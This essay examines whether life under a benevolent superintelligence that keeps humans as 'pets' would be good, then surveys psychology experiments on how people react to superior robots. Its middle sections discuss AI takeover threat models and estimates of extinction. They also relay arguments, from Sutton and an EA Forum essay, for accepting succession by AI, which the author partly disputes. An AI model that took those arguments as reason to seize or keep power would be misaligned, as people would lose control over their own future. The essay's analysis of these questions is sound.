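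He had been much gloomier a few months before. According to the blog Afflictor, he told the *Australian Financial Review* in early 2015 that computers were certain to take over and that the future was "very bad for people". In Trusted Reviews' *Apple's Steve Wozniak*, he wondered whether humans would be gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on". He had decided to treat his own dog really well after thinking about becoming a pet himself. By May he was saying that humans were already pets. The Apple news site MacDailyNews (2015) passed on his remarks that the machines won two hundred years ago because people made them too important, and "that makes us the family pet". This is closer to Butler's complaint about dependence on machinery than to a forecast about superintelligence.

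Wozniak soon changed his mind again, this time about whether machines would take over at all. In Business Insider's *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says he's not concerned about AI anymore*, he doubted that faster chips would ever make machines think as humans do, and said that any machines that did come to think independently would be partners of humans. In January 2018 he told a forum in Stockholm, "I reversed myself," explaining that machines were still far behind a young child (MacDailyNews, 2018). In February 2023 he still said that people would stay in control (MacDailyNews, 2023). The following month he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in building the most powerful AI systems (Fortune, 2023).

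In October 2025 he went further and signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence (Combs, 2025, *Prince Harry, Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon sign petition to prohibit AI*). According to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Machines that kept people as pets would not be under human control, however kind they were, so the statement Wozniak signed rules out the future he had found comforting ten years earlier. But his reasons can't be inferred from his signature alone. He had mostly stopped expecting that future, and in none of these later remarks did he say that a pet's life would be bad.

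His reasons for optimism in 2015 were thin. People who preserve nature usually try to save species and habitats rather than individual animals, and they shoot deer to do it. One MacDailyNews reader joked that if machines treated people the way the reader's household treated its two cats, "bring it on", but would not trust a visit to the vet. Even loving owners neuter their pets, choose their company and have them put down. Anyone who thinks life as a pet would be good must be imagining something closer to life as a permanent guest in a very good hotel. Elon Musk made a similar comparison as a warning in 2015, saying that superintelligent robots would treat people like "pet Labradors".

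A better argument starts from what makes a life go well. Hedonists think this depends only on the balance of pleasure over pain, so they have no reason to care who holds final power except for its effects on how people feel. Critics of hedonism usually cite the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want more than pleasant feelings. But the pet scenario need not involve simulated experiences. A retired teacher living under kind machines could have real friends, a real garden and grandchildren who really love her. She would have no say in what happened to humanity, but she has hardly any now. Someone who values friendship, knowledge and beauty for their own sake, as well as pleasure, could count the loss of self-government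 against her life and still judge it to be good.

### Better a happy pet than dead

The narrower claim, that such a life is better than death, came up on the internet forum LessWrong in 2024, after Yudkowsky posted an essay arguing that superintelligences would not spare Earth even the small amount of sunlight it needs. One reader commented that for humans *not* to end up as pets, machines would have to respect human property, and compared this with trying to respect the property of dogs. Nobody could be sure that a dog had understood a sale, and dogs would soon lose everything they owned. The reader suggested giving humans a basic income, so that being cheated would not ruin them permanently.

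Another reader supposed that engineers knew how to make machines care about people enough to keep them as pets, but not how to make them care more. He asked why human values should rule out such a life, and looked for the source of the aversion in two theories of human values popular on the forum. One traces values to evolution, but the nearest equivalent for human ancestors was living under a far more powerful human, such as Genghis Khan, and rebelling would have hurt their chances of leaving descendants. The other traces values to early experience, and almost everyone starts life in the care of much more powerful beings, their parents. He expected this to leave people with mixed but mostly good feelings about dependence.

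He then asked what refusing would mean once machines were in charge. People could suffocate, or live wild in a nature reserve run by an AI. "It's better to be a happy pet than to be dead," he concluded. He added that many people today do not live by their own strength and their lives still have value, so living that way can't be necessary for a worthwhile life.

That last point is right. Babies, people on ventilators and many of the very old depend on others for nearly everything, and it would be monstrous to say that their lives have no value. But something could still be lost if everyone became dependent at once. A patient's nurse answers to a hospital and a court, and other people may well depend on the patient.

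The argument from evolution is weaker. Genghis Khan lived about eight hundred years ago, and humans mostly evolved long before that, in small bands. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm has argued that hunter-gatherers regularly joined forces to mock, ignore, drive out and occasionally kill men who tried to dominate them. If he is right, humans may well have evolved to resent a master, even though no machine ruled over them as they evolved.

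The same reader thought that feelings about being a pet should hardly matter even now, while people can still decide whether to build superintelligence. He thought an international ban might be a good idea if it gave researchers time to make machines that cared more about people, and a bad one if it raised the risk of extinction. In either case, he expected the decision to rest on the wish not to die. But two policies could carry about the same risk of death and differ mainly in whether humans keep control, and someone choosing between them would have good reason to consider how she feels about being a pet.

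The readers also disagreed about what a pet would lose. One thought that humans would be pets "at best", even if machines respected their property, because human decisions would no longer affect where civilisation went. Individuals might still have great freedom in their personal lives. The reader who had raised the comparison with dogs replied that humans would no longer steer their own lives either. That is a much larger loss, since most people already have no influence over civilisation, but few adults have had no say in where they sleep or whom they marry. Someone in either condition could be called a pet, but a person could reasonably accept the first and dread the second.

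In another exchange under the essay, a reader took the rare position that, from a selfish point of view, he might prefer that a machine kill everyone rather than care very slightly about the wishes of weaker beings. He argued that a machine with slight traces of such care might also have slight traces of other human-like desires, such as the desire to enjoy an enemy's suffering or exercise arbitrary power. He was comparing death with whatever that mixture of desires might produce, including torture, and not with a comfortable life. He was also counting on copies of himself carrying on elsewhere in the multiverse, and he admitted to being very confused about the whole subject.

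### Contentment as evidence

If machines kept people as pets and the people said they were happy, critics could object that they were content only because they had no alternative. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, an idea that owes most to Jon Elster and Amartya Sen.

Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He used the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that people form without meaning to because the alternatives are out of reach. He distinguished it from the deliberate self-discipline of a Stoic who trains himself to want less, and from preferences that people learn by trying things. One way to tell an adaptive preference from a learned one is to see whether it lasts when the alternative becomes available. If a villager who could never leave says that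 she dislikes cities, but happily moves to one as soon as a road opens, her dislike was probably adaptive. Her preference for the village is not adaptive if she still holds it after living in both places.

In the pet scenario, applying Elster's test would mean offering humans their power back and seeing whether they took it. Machines confident of their own kindness might agree to this. But if the machines held power permanently, nobody could run the test, and people born into their care would never have lived any other way.

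Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, objected to judging how well people are doing by how satisfied they feel. He argued that people who live with lasting hardship learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their satisfaction can hide the hardship. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent rated themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen took this as a sign that the women had learned not to expect or claim good health.

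Both men were writing about preferences that circumstances shape more or less by accident, but a superintelligence could shape them on purpose. People have bred dogs for thousands of years to enjoy human company, so a dog's devotion is poor evidence that being owned is good for it. Likewise, if machines educated, medicated or bred humans to be content, the humans' happiness would be better evidence of the machines' skill than of the arrangement's merits.

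This is a serious objection to calling the kept life good, but it isn't enough on its own. Sen's widows lacked food and medicine, which an outsider could observe without asking them how they felt. Well-kept humans would have plenty of both but would lack control. To dismiss their contentment as mere adaptation, a critic must already have decided that lacking control is bad for them. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes made a similar point about disability in 2009. People adjust to many limits, and nobody thinks a woman is deceiving herself because she accepts that she can't fly.

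Defenders of the kept life can also reply that outsiders have no better evidence. People who say today that they would be wretched as a machine's pet have never been one, and they learned to love independence in a world where no other species rules over humans. Elster himself noticed that people sometimes want things *because* they are out of reach, so even a pet's longing for freedom might not show that freedom would suit it. In 1861 the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. By that standard, the best judges of life as a pet would be the first generation to live it, since they would remember what came before, provided the machines did not alter their minds and let them speak freely.

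The reply goes a little too far. Outsiders could look beyond reported happiness to whether people leave when they get the chance, whether those who complain are harmed, and how they raise their children. None of this would settle how much control matters, but it would help to distinguish contented people from frightened ones. Studies of how far people adjust after losing their independence are also relevant, though none of those people lived under the control of a superintelligence.

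The objection from adaptive preference is much weaker against the narrower claim that the kept life is better than death. Sen did not suggest that the widows of Bengal would have been better off dead. A contented pet could be wrong to prefer life to death only if her life were very bad in some way she couldn't notice.

### Whether machines would keep anyone

All of this assumes that machines would want to keep people. Yudkowsky thinks they would not, and he spends most of his essay about sunlight arguing that humans will not be saved just because keeping them would take few resources. A superintelligence might eventually surround the sun with collectors to capture all of its energy. Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy it collected by only about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, for $77 out of a fortune of $170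 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send $77 to a stranger unless he wants to, however small a part of his wealth it is.

Yudkowsky also argues that humans could not count on trading for the sunlight they need. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, a country that makes both hot dogs and buns faster than its neighbour still saves an hour of work by trading, and the neighbour saves five. But this does not guarantee that the weaker side can earn enough to live on, or that the stronger side won't gain more by taking its land than by trading. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work no longer paid for their hay, and many were sent to glue factories.

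Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached the same conclusion in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Living things are a convenient source of energy, and a machine that needed energy quickly might burn them. Even if it left them alone, they would freeze once the machine enclosed or dismantled the sun. Humans who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which Soares considered a danger to the machine.

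Their critics mostly agree that a machine with no concern for humans would kill them, but doubt that a machine would have none. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has debated Yudkowsky for years, argued in reply to Soares that keeping humans alive would take so few resources that even the faintest concern might be enough. Other critics thought the comparison with Arnault was unfair, because he gives money to charity and humans would be asking only to keep what they already have. One reader asked people to imagine that Arnault had seized their company, which earned $77 a year, and built it into an empire. If they then asked him for a pension of $77 so that they didn't starve, he would probably pay.

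A defender of Yudkowsky replied that humans would be one claimant among many, since every earlier generation of AI might want a planet too, and that a machine that cared slightly about thousands of things would have no particular reason to choose humans. Soares was not persuaded by Christiano but did not claim to be certain. He said his post was meant to show only what a wholly indifferent machine would do.

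Christiano thought that a takeover by AI had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, and he took Soares to be implying a chance closer to 99 per cent. Another participant, who also believed that machines might spare people, thought that a takeover by machines with the wrong goals had about a 40 per cent chance of killing more than half of humanity and about a 20 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent. He did not count people as killed if the machines let them live out a normal lifespan and then allowed human civilisation to end. He said it would be "totally insane" to rely on such estimates. They are guesses, but they show that people who take the danger seriously can still think it quite likely that most humans would live.

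*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a superintelligence that kept humans alive would probably treat them well. The post grants that people treat many animals terribly, but points out that factory-farmed animals suffer because they are useful, and that making them suffer less would cost money. A superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would not have this reason to mistreat them. Because large language models learn from human writing, their successors might have about as much goodwill towards humans as humans would have towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, if keeping it alive were safe and took almost no resources. People would then live very well on a tiny share of the universe, but they would permanently lose the chance to grow into anything comparable to the machines.

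Readers of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* replied that this outcome depends on a very narrow range of goodwill. With slightly less, the machines would find a better use for the matter and energy humans need, and with slightly more they would share power. One reader pointed to the fate of indigenous peoples and extinct species. Another asked what would happen if the machines were in a hurry to use up the biosphere. The author conceded that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence might let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Machines kind enough to preserve humanity might therefore still not preserve the people alive today.

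Both sides accept that leaving Earth the sunlight it needs would take very little from machines, so their dispute is about what machines will care about. No one can settle that yet, because there is no superintelligence to examine. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, living as a happy pet would still be better than dying, but no one would have that option.

### Worthy successors

Some people would regard even a future without humans as a success. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that title. In *Robot* (1999), he described them as descendants made in humanity's likeness and as humanity's best chance of a long future. He thought people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out" when humans had nothing more to contribute. He expected humans to arrange a comfortable retirement for themselves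 first, with machine industry paying for it, so his version includes something like the pet scenario before humans disappear.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by trial and error, has defended a similar view. In a 2023 talk in Shanghai he urged people to prepare for succession by AI rather than resist it. Two years later, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons for thinking it inevitable:

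1. no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity and can decide what should happen;
2. researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions;
3. they will not stop at the human level;
4. the most intelligent beings will, over time, gain resources and power.

The first of these is a political fact that governments could change, at least for a while. And inevitability would not make succession good, any more than it makes death good. Sutton told Patel that people could choose whether to regard the machines as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. He is inviting people to choose pride more than arguing that they should, but he is right that the same events could strike people either way.

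An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible, disputes the common claim that even a small reduction in existential risk from AI is worth almost any delay because so much future value is at stake. The author accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that would destroy all complex life. But he argues that if AI took over, or even drove humans to extinction, civilisation could continue and might fill the galaxy with minds whose lives went well. Someone who cares impartially about all conscious beings should ask how good those lives would be, whatever the species. The author suspects that many people call for delay because they are attached to the human species as a category. He points out that every generation dies and hands the world to people who did not exist before.

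He concedes that extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time. This weakens his comparison with children succeeding their parents, because children normally do so without killing them. Nobody would excuse killing everyone in Portugal on the grounds that equally happy people would move in.

The strongest objection is that the successors might not be "worthy". Nobody knows whether they would be conscious. In 2014 Bostrom warned of a society full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, which he called a Disneyland without children. Even conscious machines might care about nothing that a human would recognise as worthwhile. Several readers of the essay raised similar objections. The author replied that a machine civilisation might be much worse than a human one or much better, and that people should suspend judgement until they know more.

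But if people should suspend judgement, they should also wait. A civilisation could spend a century finding out whether machines can feel anything and still build its successors afterwards, but it could not undo being replaced by unfeeling machines. A century is short compared with the billions of years that the argument is about. The author's best reply is that delay would harm people alive now, who might otherwise live to see cures for ageing and disease. He thinks that anyone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15 per cent has a personal reason to go faster. That may be so, but his reply relies on the interests of living humans, who also have an interest in not being replaced.

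People who see the machines as their children may not feel defeated by taking a lower place, since parents are often delighted when a child outdoes them. But parents have usually raised that child themselves, and they hope to stay in touch. Moravec and Sutton do not show that people would feel the same way about a company's software.

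## What experiments show about being outperformed by machines

Turing expected people to feel humbled by cleverer machines even if people could still switch the machines off. Psychologists have since tested a similar prediction, usually by showing people videos, pictures or articles about capable machines and asking how they feel. The results can be hard to interpret because a machine good enough to outrank people is often good enough to take their jobs too. A warehouse worker who dislikes a robot that packs boxes faster than she does may mind being second best, or she may be worried about losing her income.

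A clean test of how people respond to being outperformed would guarantee a packer's job and pay and vary only whether a machine packs faster than she does. Few studies come close. In most, researchers ask participants separate questions about different kinds of threat and see which answers change.

### Two kinds of threat

Psychologists call danger to jobs, safety and resources "realistic threat". Two other ideas are meant to describe what might trouble people even if none of those were at risk.

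Distinctiveness threat is the feeling that the line between humans and machines is blurring and that humans are no longer special. The idea comes from social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s to explain hostility between human groups. They argued that people get part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to be clearly different from others, and preferably better. Researchers who apply the theory to machines treat humanity as one group and robots as the other.

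Researchers measure distinctiveness threat by asking people how far they agree with a few statements, generally on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement is "Technological advancements in the area of robotics are threatening to human uniqueness." Another questionnaire includes "I think the development of robots blurs the boundaries between humans and machines." Only the first statement mentions a threat. A robotics enthusiast might strongly agree with the second and be delighted about it, so a high score on it doesn't necessarily indicate distress.

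Status threat is the feeling that another person, group or machine endangers one's rank. Researchers first studied it among colleagues, for example by asking employees whether a talented newcomer puts their standing in the team at risk.

A person can feel outranked by a machine without feeling that it blurs the line between humans and machines, or the reverse. A translator may admit that a program translates better than she does and still see nothing human in it. A companion robot that gossips and tells jokes but translates badly might blur the line without outranking her. Her own rank is also distinct from the rank of the human species, and someone who has never been the best at anything may not care much about either.

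### Robots that look human

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, varied how human a robot looked and whether it could outperform people. They showed each of 311 Americans recruited online one of four videos made to look like a documentary about the future of robotics. Each video lasted about four minutes and included a one-minute interview with a robot.

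About half of the participants saw an interview with Geminoid HI-2, an android replica of the engineer who made it, with skin, hair and clothes. The rest saw NAO, which has a head, arms and legs but is obviously a machine. The interviews used the same recorded voice and words. In two of the videos, the robot and the narrator claimed that the new machines could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other two, they claimed only that the machines could do these things.

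Participants then rated how much robots in general threatened human identity, and how much they threatened jobs, safety and resources. The average scores, where 7 is the most threatening, were as follows.

| Robot in the video | Threat to human identity | Threat to jobs, safety and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Android that outperforms humans | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 3.87 | 4.33 |
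| NAO that outperforms humans | 3.65 | 4.25 |
| NAO, no comparison with humans | 3.74 | 4.49 |

Hearing that robots could outperform humans made people feel more threatened only if the robot looked human. With NAO, which looks less human, threat scores were slightly lower when people heard that it was superior, but the difference could have been due to chance. Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected superiority to matter on its own, but acknowledged that it did not.

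This fits poorly with Turing's prediction, but people may not have believed that a robot like NAO could beat anyone at tennis. In a pilot study, 85 other people rated the two robots about equally capable of physical and mental tasks. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because someone can think a robot capable of playing tennis and still not believe that it would win.

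The android results don't isolate hurt pride either. Hearing that the android was superior raised both kinds of threat by similar amounts, and people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other. Yogeeswaran and colleagues point out that androids of this kind could be hard to tell from people and would be especially dangerous in a conflict, so participants may simply have been afraid of them. Those who saw the superior android were also less willing to support robotics research, averaging 5.1 out of 10, compared with 5.9 among those who saw the same android without the comparison.

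*Blurring human-machine distinctions* (Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, 2016) reports two studies of appearance alone, in which people looked at photographs of robots and rated the damage that such robots might do to humans and their identity. Some robots were plainly mechanical, such as a snake-like robot and a four-legged explorer that Toshiba used at the Fukushima nuclear plant, some had a roughly human shape, and some were androids that closely resembled people. In both studies, the androids worried people most and the mechanical robots least. The 182 participants in one study also rated how much of a mind each robot had, but the robot's appearance, rather than its supposed mind, accounted for their concern. In the other study, people judged that androids did the most to undermine the distinction between humans and robots, and this judgement accounted for the damage they expected.

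Ferrari and colleagues compare androids to impostors. Groups often react harshly to outsiders who pass as members, and in one experiment gay participants thought a straight man who claimed to be gay blurred the boundary between gay and straight people. If the comparison is right, people object to androids for passing as human rather than for being better than humans.

Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *I, Robot*, repeated the experiment with 55 Dutch students and found a similar pattern. Androids scored an average of 5.8 out of 7 for blurring the line between humans and machines, while mechanical robots scored 1.9. For damage to humans and their identity, androids averaged 4.1 and mechanical robots 2.0. The students were far surer that androids blurred the line than that androids would do damage. The differences between the two types of robot are large, but the students took part for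 course credit, most were women, and their average age was about nineteen. Each student also saw all the types of robot, which can lead people to exaggerate the contrast.

The photographs gave people no information about how intelligent the robots were. The studies are good evidence that people dislike machines that could pass for human, but that dislike may not extend to a superintelligence, which might have no body and run on computers that look nothing like a person.

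### Machines that do better

Research on how people compare themselves with one another may explain why NAO's superiority made so little difference. Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people judge themselves mainly against others who resemble them. Abraham Tesser later argued that being outdone hurts most when the rival is close and the skill matters to the person who loses. People may not see a machine as a similar or close rival, so being outperformed by one may hurt less, just as people don't feel humiliated when a forklift lifts more than they can.

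This could apply to superintelligence in either direction. A machine might be so different from people that they would see as little point in comparing themselves with it as in competing with a forklift. But if it could tell a good joke or comfort a widow, people would be inclined to compare themselves with it whatever it looked like, and it would outdo them at things they care about far more than lifting.

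In a 2019 experiment at Cornell University, Alap Kshirsagar and colleagues had 60 people race a robot at a dull task over ten rounds, with real money at stake, and varied how well the robot performed. When the robot did better, people liked it less, thought themselves less competent and worked slightly less hard. Unlike with NAO's supposed victories at tennis, the participants themselves lost to the robot. But each loss also lowered their chance of winning the prize, so the experiment again didn't separate the effect of losing rank from the effect of losing something else.

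Grundke (2023), in *If machines outperform humans*, measured status threat in two experiments. In a laboratory experiment with 104 people, a robot did better than a human at creative tasks with words, and in an online experiment with 589 people, an artificial intelligence did. People felt more status threat towards machines that outperformed humans. The more status threat they felt, the more willing they were to interact with the machine, whereas people who feel this threat from a human colleague usually want less to do with that colleague. Grundke suggests that people accept the feeling because they expect the machine to help them with their own work.

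Grundke's study is probably the best evidence that people can mind being outranked by a machine and still choose to be. But Grundke did not vary how threatened people felt. She found that people who felt more threatened were also more willing to use the machine, and both feelings may have risen because the machine impressed them. Her participants also remained the machine's users. An office worker who asks a program to improve her letters can ignore its advice, so her willingness to use it is weak evidence of whether she would let it run her life.

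People's responses also seem to depend on what they think a superior machine is for. In a pilot study in the supplement to *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026), 331 British participants read one of two summaries of what experts supposedly believe. One said that AI would probably become far more intelligent than even the cleverest human, and the other said that it would not match human intelligence in the foreseeable future. People who read that AI would surpass humans rated it as more dangerous (5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.1), but they also trusted it more.

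In another pilot study, 374 people read about OmegaAI, a fictional system that either found a promising vaccine within minutes or failed to. They were impressed by the successful version and thought it more intelligent than an average human. They also trusted it much more than the version that failed and rated it as slightly less dangerous, though Myers and Everett caution that the evidence on danger is weak. So machine superiority alarmed people as a general forecast, but apparently not when the machine had found a promising vaccine. In both studies, people expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral than the less intelligent one, but still less moral than an average human. Many of them might therefore doubt that the machines in the pet scenario would be kind.

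Neither pilot study asked whether people felt diminished. Myers and Everett measured perceived danger and trust, but a person can feel safe with a machine and still feel diminished by it.

People can also worry about their livelihoods without meeting a superior machine. Yam, Tang and colleagues found in *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors* that exposure to robots made people feel less secure in their jobs, even in industries that robots did not threaten. In one of their studies, engineers in India who felt insecure because of robots also reported more burnout and more rudeness at work. Robots are a long way from superintelligence, but these effects show that researchers could easily mistake the fear of losing a job for distress that humans are no longer the most capable.

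In a survey that Ferrari and colleagues describe, people responded badly to scenarios in which robots held citizenship or marked schoolchildren's tests. This is a better clue to the effect of authority, as opposed to ability. Marking tests takes no great intelligence, but a teacher has power over her pupils. An experiment that varied a machine's authority but not its ability would be much more informative about subordination than any of the studies above.

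### Redefining what is human

People can also respond to a superior machine by changing what they value in themselves. Social identity theorists call it social creativity when a group that is losing on one measure decides that a different measure matters more. The roboticist Frédéric Kaplan suggested that this had already happened with chess, which people stopped seeing as typically human once machines could play it.

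Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested the idea in experiments with nearly 5,000 people, which they describe in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They first divided human attributes into those that people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those that people think only humans have, such as humour, beliefs and a personality. In the main test, according to Stanford's business school, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human.

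People who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that only humans seemed to have, such as personality, morality and relationships, but did not give lower ratings to logic or language. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect". It looks like a fairly cheerful way of coping, since people found more to value in being human. But Santoro and Monin collected their data before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and they wonder whether people who now use such systems every day would react the same way.

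More recent experiments found that people did come to see a trait as less essential to humans after reading that machines had it. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (BMC Psychology, 2025) describes three experiments with a total of 920 people, who took part through a Chinese survey platform. In one, some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT and Ernie Bot, a Chinese chatbot, had reached a remarkable level of agency, meaning the ability to think, plan and act. Others read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a control group read nothing. People who had read about the impressive systems rated agency as less essential to humans, at 4.7 on average, compared with 5.0 in the control group and 5.2 among those who had read about vacuum cleaners.

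The second experiment, with 350 people, also measured distinctiveness threat. Scores averaged 5.1 out of 7 among people who read about advanced systems and 4.1 among those who read about simple ones. This difference partly explained why the first group rated agency as less essential to humans, but its contribution was small, and the range of plausible values reached almost to zero. Ratings of the ability to feel, which most people still think machines lack, did not change.

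Participants in these experiments rated what is essential on a single scale from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans", which makes the results hard to interpret. Someone who has just learned that chatbots can plan might move towards the robot end because planning now seems important to robots, without it seeming any less essential to humans. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans and found no such drop. The results may differ because the questions differed, not because people's feelings about AI have changed since ChatGPT.

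People also appear to shift their standards outside the laboratory. *Moving the Goal Posts*, a preprint, compared discussions in Reddit art forums and reviews on the art site Artnet from before ChatGPT's release with later ones. In the later writing, people gave more weight to criteria that do not apply to art made by AI. This comparison is valuable because the critics were doing their normal work, without a psychologist prompting them to think about machines, although other things also changed in the art world over the same period. In an online experiment, people who first judged a sculpture made by AI also gave more weight to such criteria when they then judged one made by a human.

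People can fall back on the attributes machines lack only while machines still lack some. A superintelligence might be cleverer, funnier and better company than people. People could still value being human because it is what they are, or value a friend's joke because the friend made it, even if machines told better ones. But the experiments tested attributes that people believed machines lacked, so they can't show how people would cope if they thought machines had every human attribute.

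Being far surpassed by a machine may be easier in one respect than being nearly matched by one. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines show social and emotional abilities, people see them as having something like a human mind, and then see other people as a little less human. In an experiment that the psychology news site PsyPost describes, watching a robot dance had this effect when participants had read that its abilities were about as good as a human's, but made people seem more human when participants had read that it had infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision. People's pride doesn't depend on having X-ray vision, so this does not show that they would be equally untroubled by a machine with superhuman wisdom. The result does fit the studies of androids, in which resemblance bothered people more than superiority.

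### How people treat one another

*Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) reports eight studies of whether people who see robots as a threat are less helpful to other people. Two reanalysed large European surveys, one surveyed 148 people, and five were experiments.

The survey figures are weak evidence, even though they cover more than 50,000 people. For the 2017 survey, the measure of helpfulness appears to be a national average, such as 33 per cent for France and 51 per cent for the Netherlands, rather than a record of what each respondent did. The analysis therefore mostly compares 28 countries, and rich countries score much higher on helpfulness. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for wealth and other differences, one extra point of perceived threat went with a drop of only half a percentage point in helpfulness. In the 2012 survey, respondents said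 whether they themselves supported humanitarian aid. Those who felt more threatened by robots supported it less, but the difference was again very small, and people who are anxious about robots may be anxious about many things.

The experiments are more informative because the researchers varied how threatening robots seemed. In four online experiments with 270 to 400 people each, participants watched videos, saw news pages or did a writing task. Those in the high-threat groups then said they would be less helpful. Xu and colleagues found that anxiety about the future of the group explained part of the effect. In one experiment, the threat made people less willing to help outsiders but not members of their own group. In the last experiment, the researchers asked 161 people to write letters of encouragement to people in need, and those who felt threatened did less of this too. Writing a letter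 is an action rather than a stated intention, though it takes very little effort.

Other research suggests the opposite. In 2020 Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray published six studies in which reminding people of robot workers made them less prejudiced against other races and religions. They proposed that differences between humans seem smaller in comparison with robots. The same reminder also led people to divide pay more equally between their own group and others in a simulated economy. Xu and colleagues used materials from this research in two of their own experiments, so different stories about robots don't fully explain the conflicting results. The effect may depend on whether people see robots as one more danger or as outsiders who make other humans seem part of their own group. Nobody seems to know which view would be more common under a superintelligence.

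A related series of experiments tested whether capable robots make people want clearer ranks among humans. Feng Yu of Wuhan University, who also worked on the helpfulness research, ran the experiments with colleagues, and *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes them. The researchers reasoned that robots make people feel less in control of their lives, and that people then look for order elsewhere. A strict hierarchy provides order because everyone knows who gives the instructions.

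In the first of three experiments, 270 Chinese participants read an article that either warned that robots would replace human labour or dismissed them as a fad. Those who read the warning felt less in control, and people who felt less in control had a stronger preference for hierarchy. In the second, with 400 people, some participants also wrote about a time when they had been in control. Among them, the warning no longer increased the preference for hierarchy. In the third, 458 people watched videos of robots that either succeeded or struggled at carrying boxes, opening doors and holding conversations. The capable robots increased the preference for hierarchy among people who had read that society was disordered and badly prepared for AI, but had no significant effect on people who had read that good laws were in place.

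This suggests that a feeling of control matters more than a robot's abilities. Everyone in the third experiment's high-threat group saw the same videos, and the robots' effect depended on whether people thought somebody was in charge of them. A kind superintelligence would keep society extremely orderly, so the theory might predict that some people would welcome its rule as a relief from uncertainty. But the experiments covered only ranks among humans, and it would be a large step to assume that people who want a firm boss at work also want to be ruled by a machine.

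Yu mentions two limits. The experiments may not have distinguished robots from AI in general, and all the participants came from China, where he thinks people accept unequal ranks more readily than people in the West do.

### From unease to despair

None of these experiments found anything close to despair. In the study by Yogeeswaran and colleagues, even the people who felt most threatened seemed only somewhat uneasy. They gave an average score of 4.56 for the threat to human identity, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is strong agreement. Hearing that the android could outperform humans had raised that score by 0.69 points, less than half the typical distance between a participant's score and the average.

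These studies compared the averages of groups of about 80 people, so they would be unlikely to detect it if one person in fifty found the idea of superior machines unbearable. They also included no questions that would identify such people, such as whether life would still be worth living or whether they would rather die than live under machines. Someone who strongly agrees that robots threaten human uniqueness may feel only mild regret about it, as many people do about the decline of handwriting.

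The experiments also lasted only minutes. Long exposure might make people feel better. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that people get used to an android's odd appearance after meeting it a few times. But long exposure might also make people feel worse, if they gradually lost the skills and responsibilities that had given them confidence. And participants could close the video and return to a world that humans still ran, so they may have been picturing just an impressive gadget.

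### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have lived with superior machines for much longer than any experiment lasts. Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In East Asia, the best players begin full-time training as children and become celebrities. In March 2016, Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in history, played five games against AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. He had expected to win easily but lost four.

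Lee retired in November 2019, at the age of 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated". This is about as pure a case of lost status as real life is likely to provide, because the machine made first place among humans seem worth less to him without taking his job. Tournaments were still for humans, and DeepMind had paid him to play.

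Lee had other reasons to stop. He had been in a long dispute with the Korean professional association, and younger players had overtaken him, as usually happens to Go players in their thirties. He also kept playing for more than three years after the match. In 2024 he gave the *New York Times* a somewhat different account. He said that losing to AI had meant "my entire world was collapsing", and that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had learned Go as an art in which a player's style expresses something about the player, and that was hard to reconcile with a program that just found the most effective move. He might therefore have been unhappy even if the program had been slightly worse than he was.

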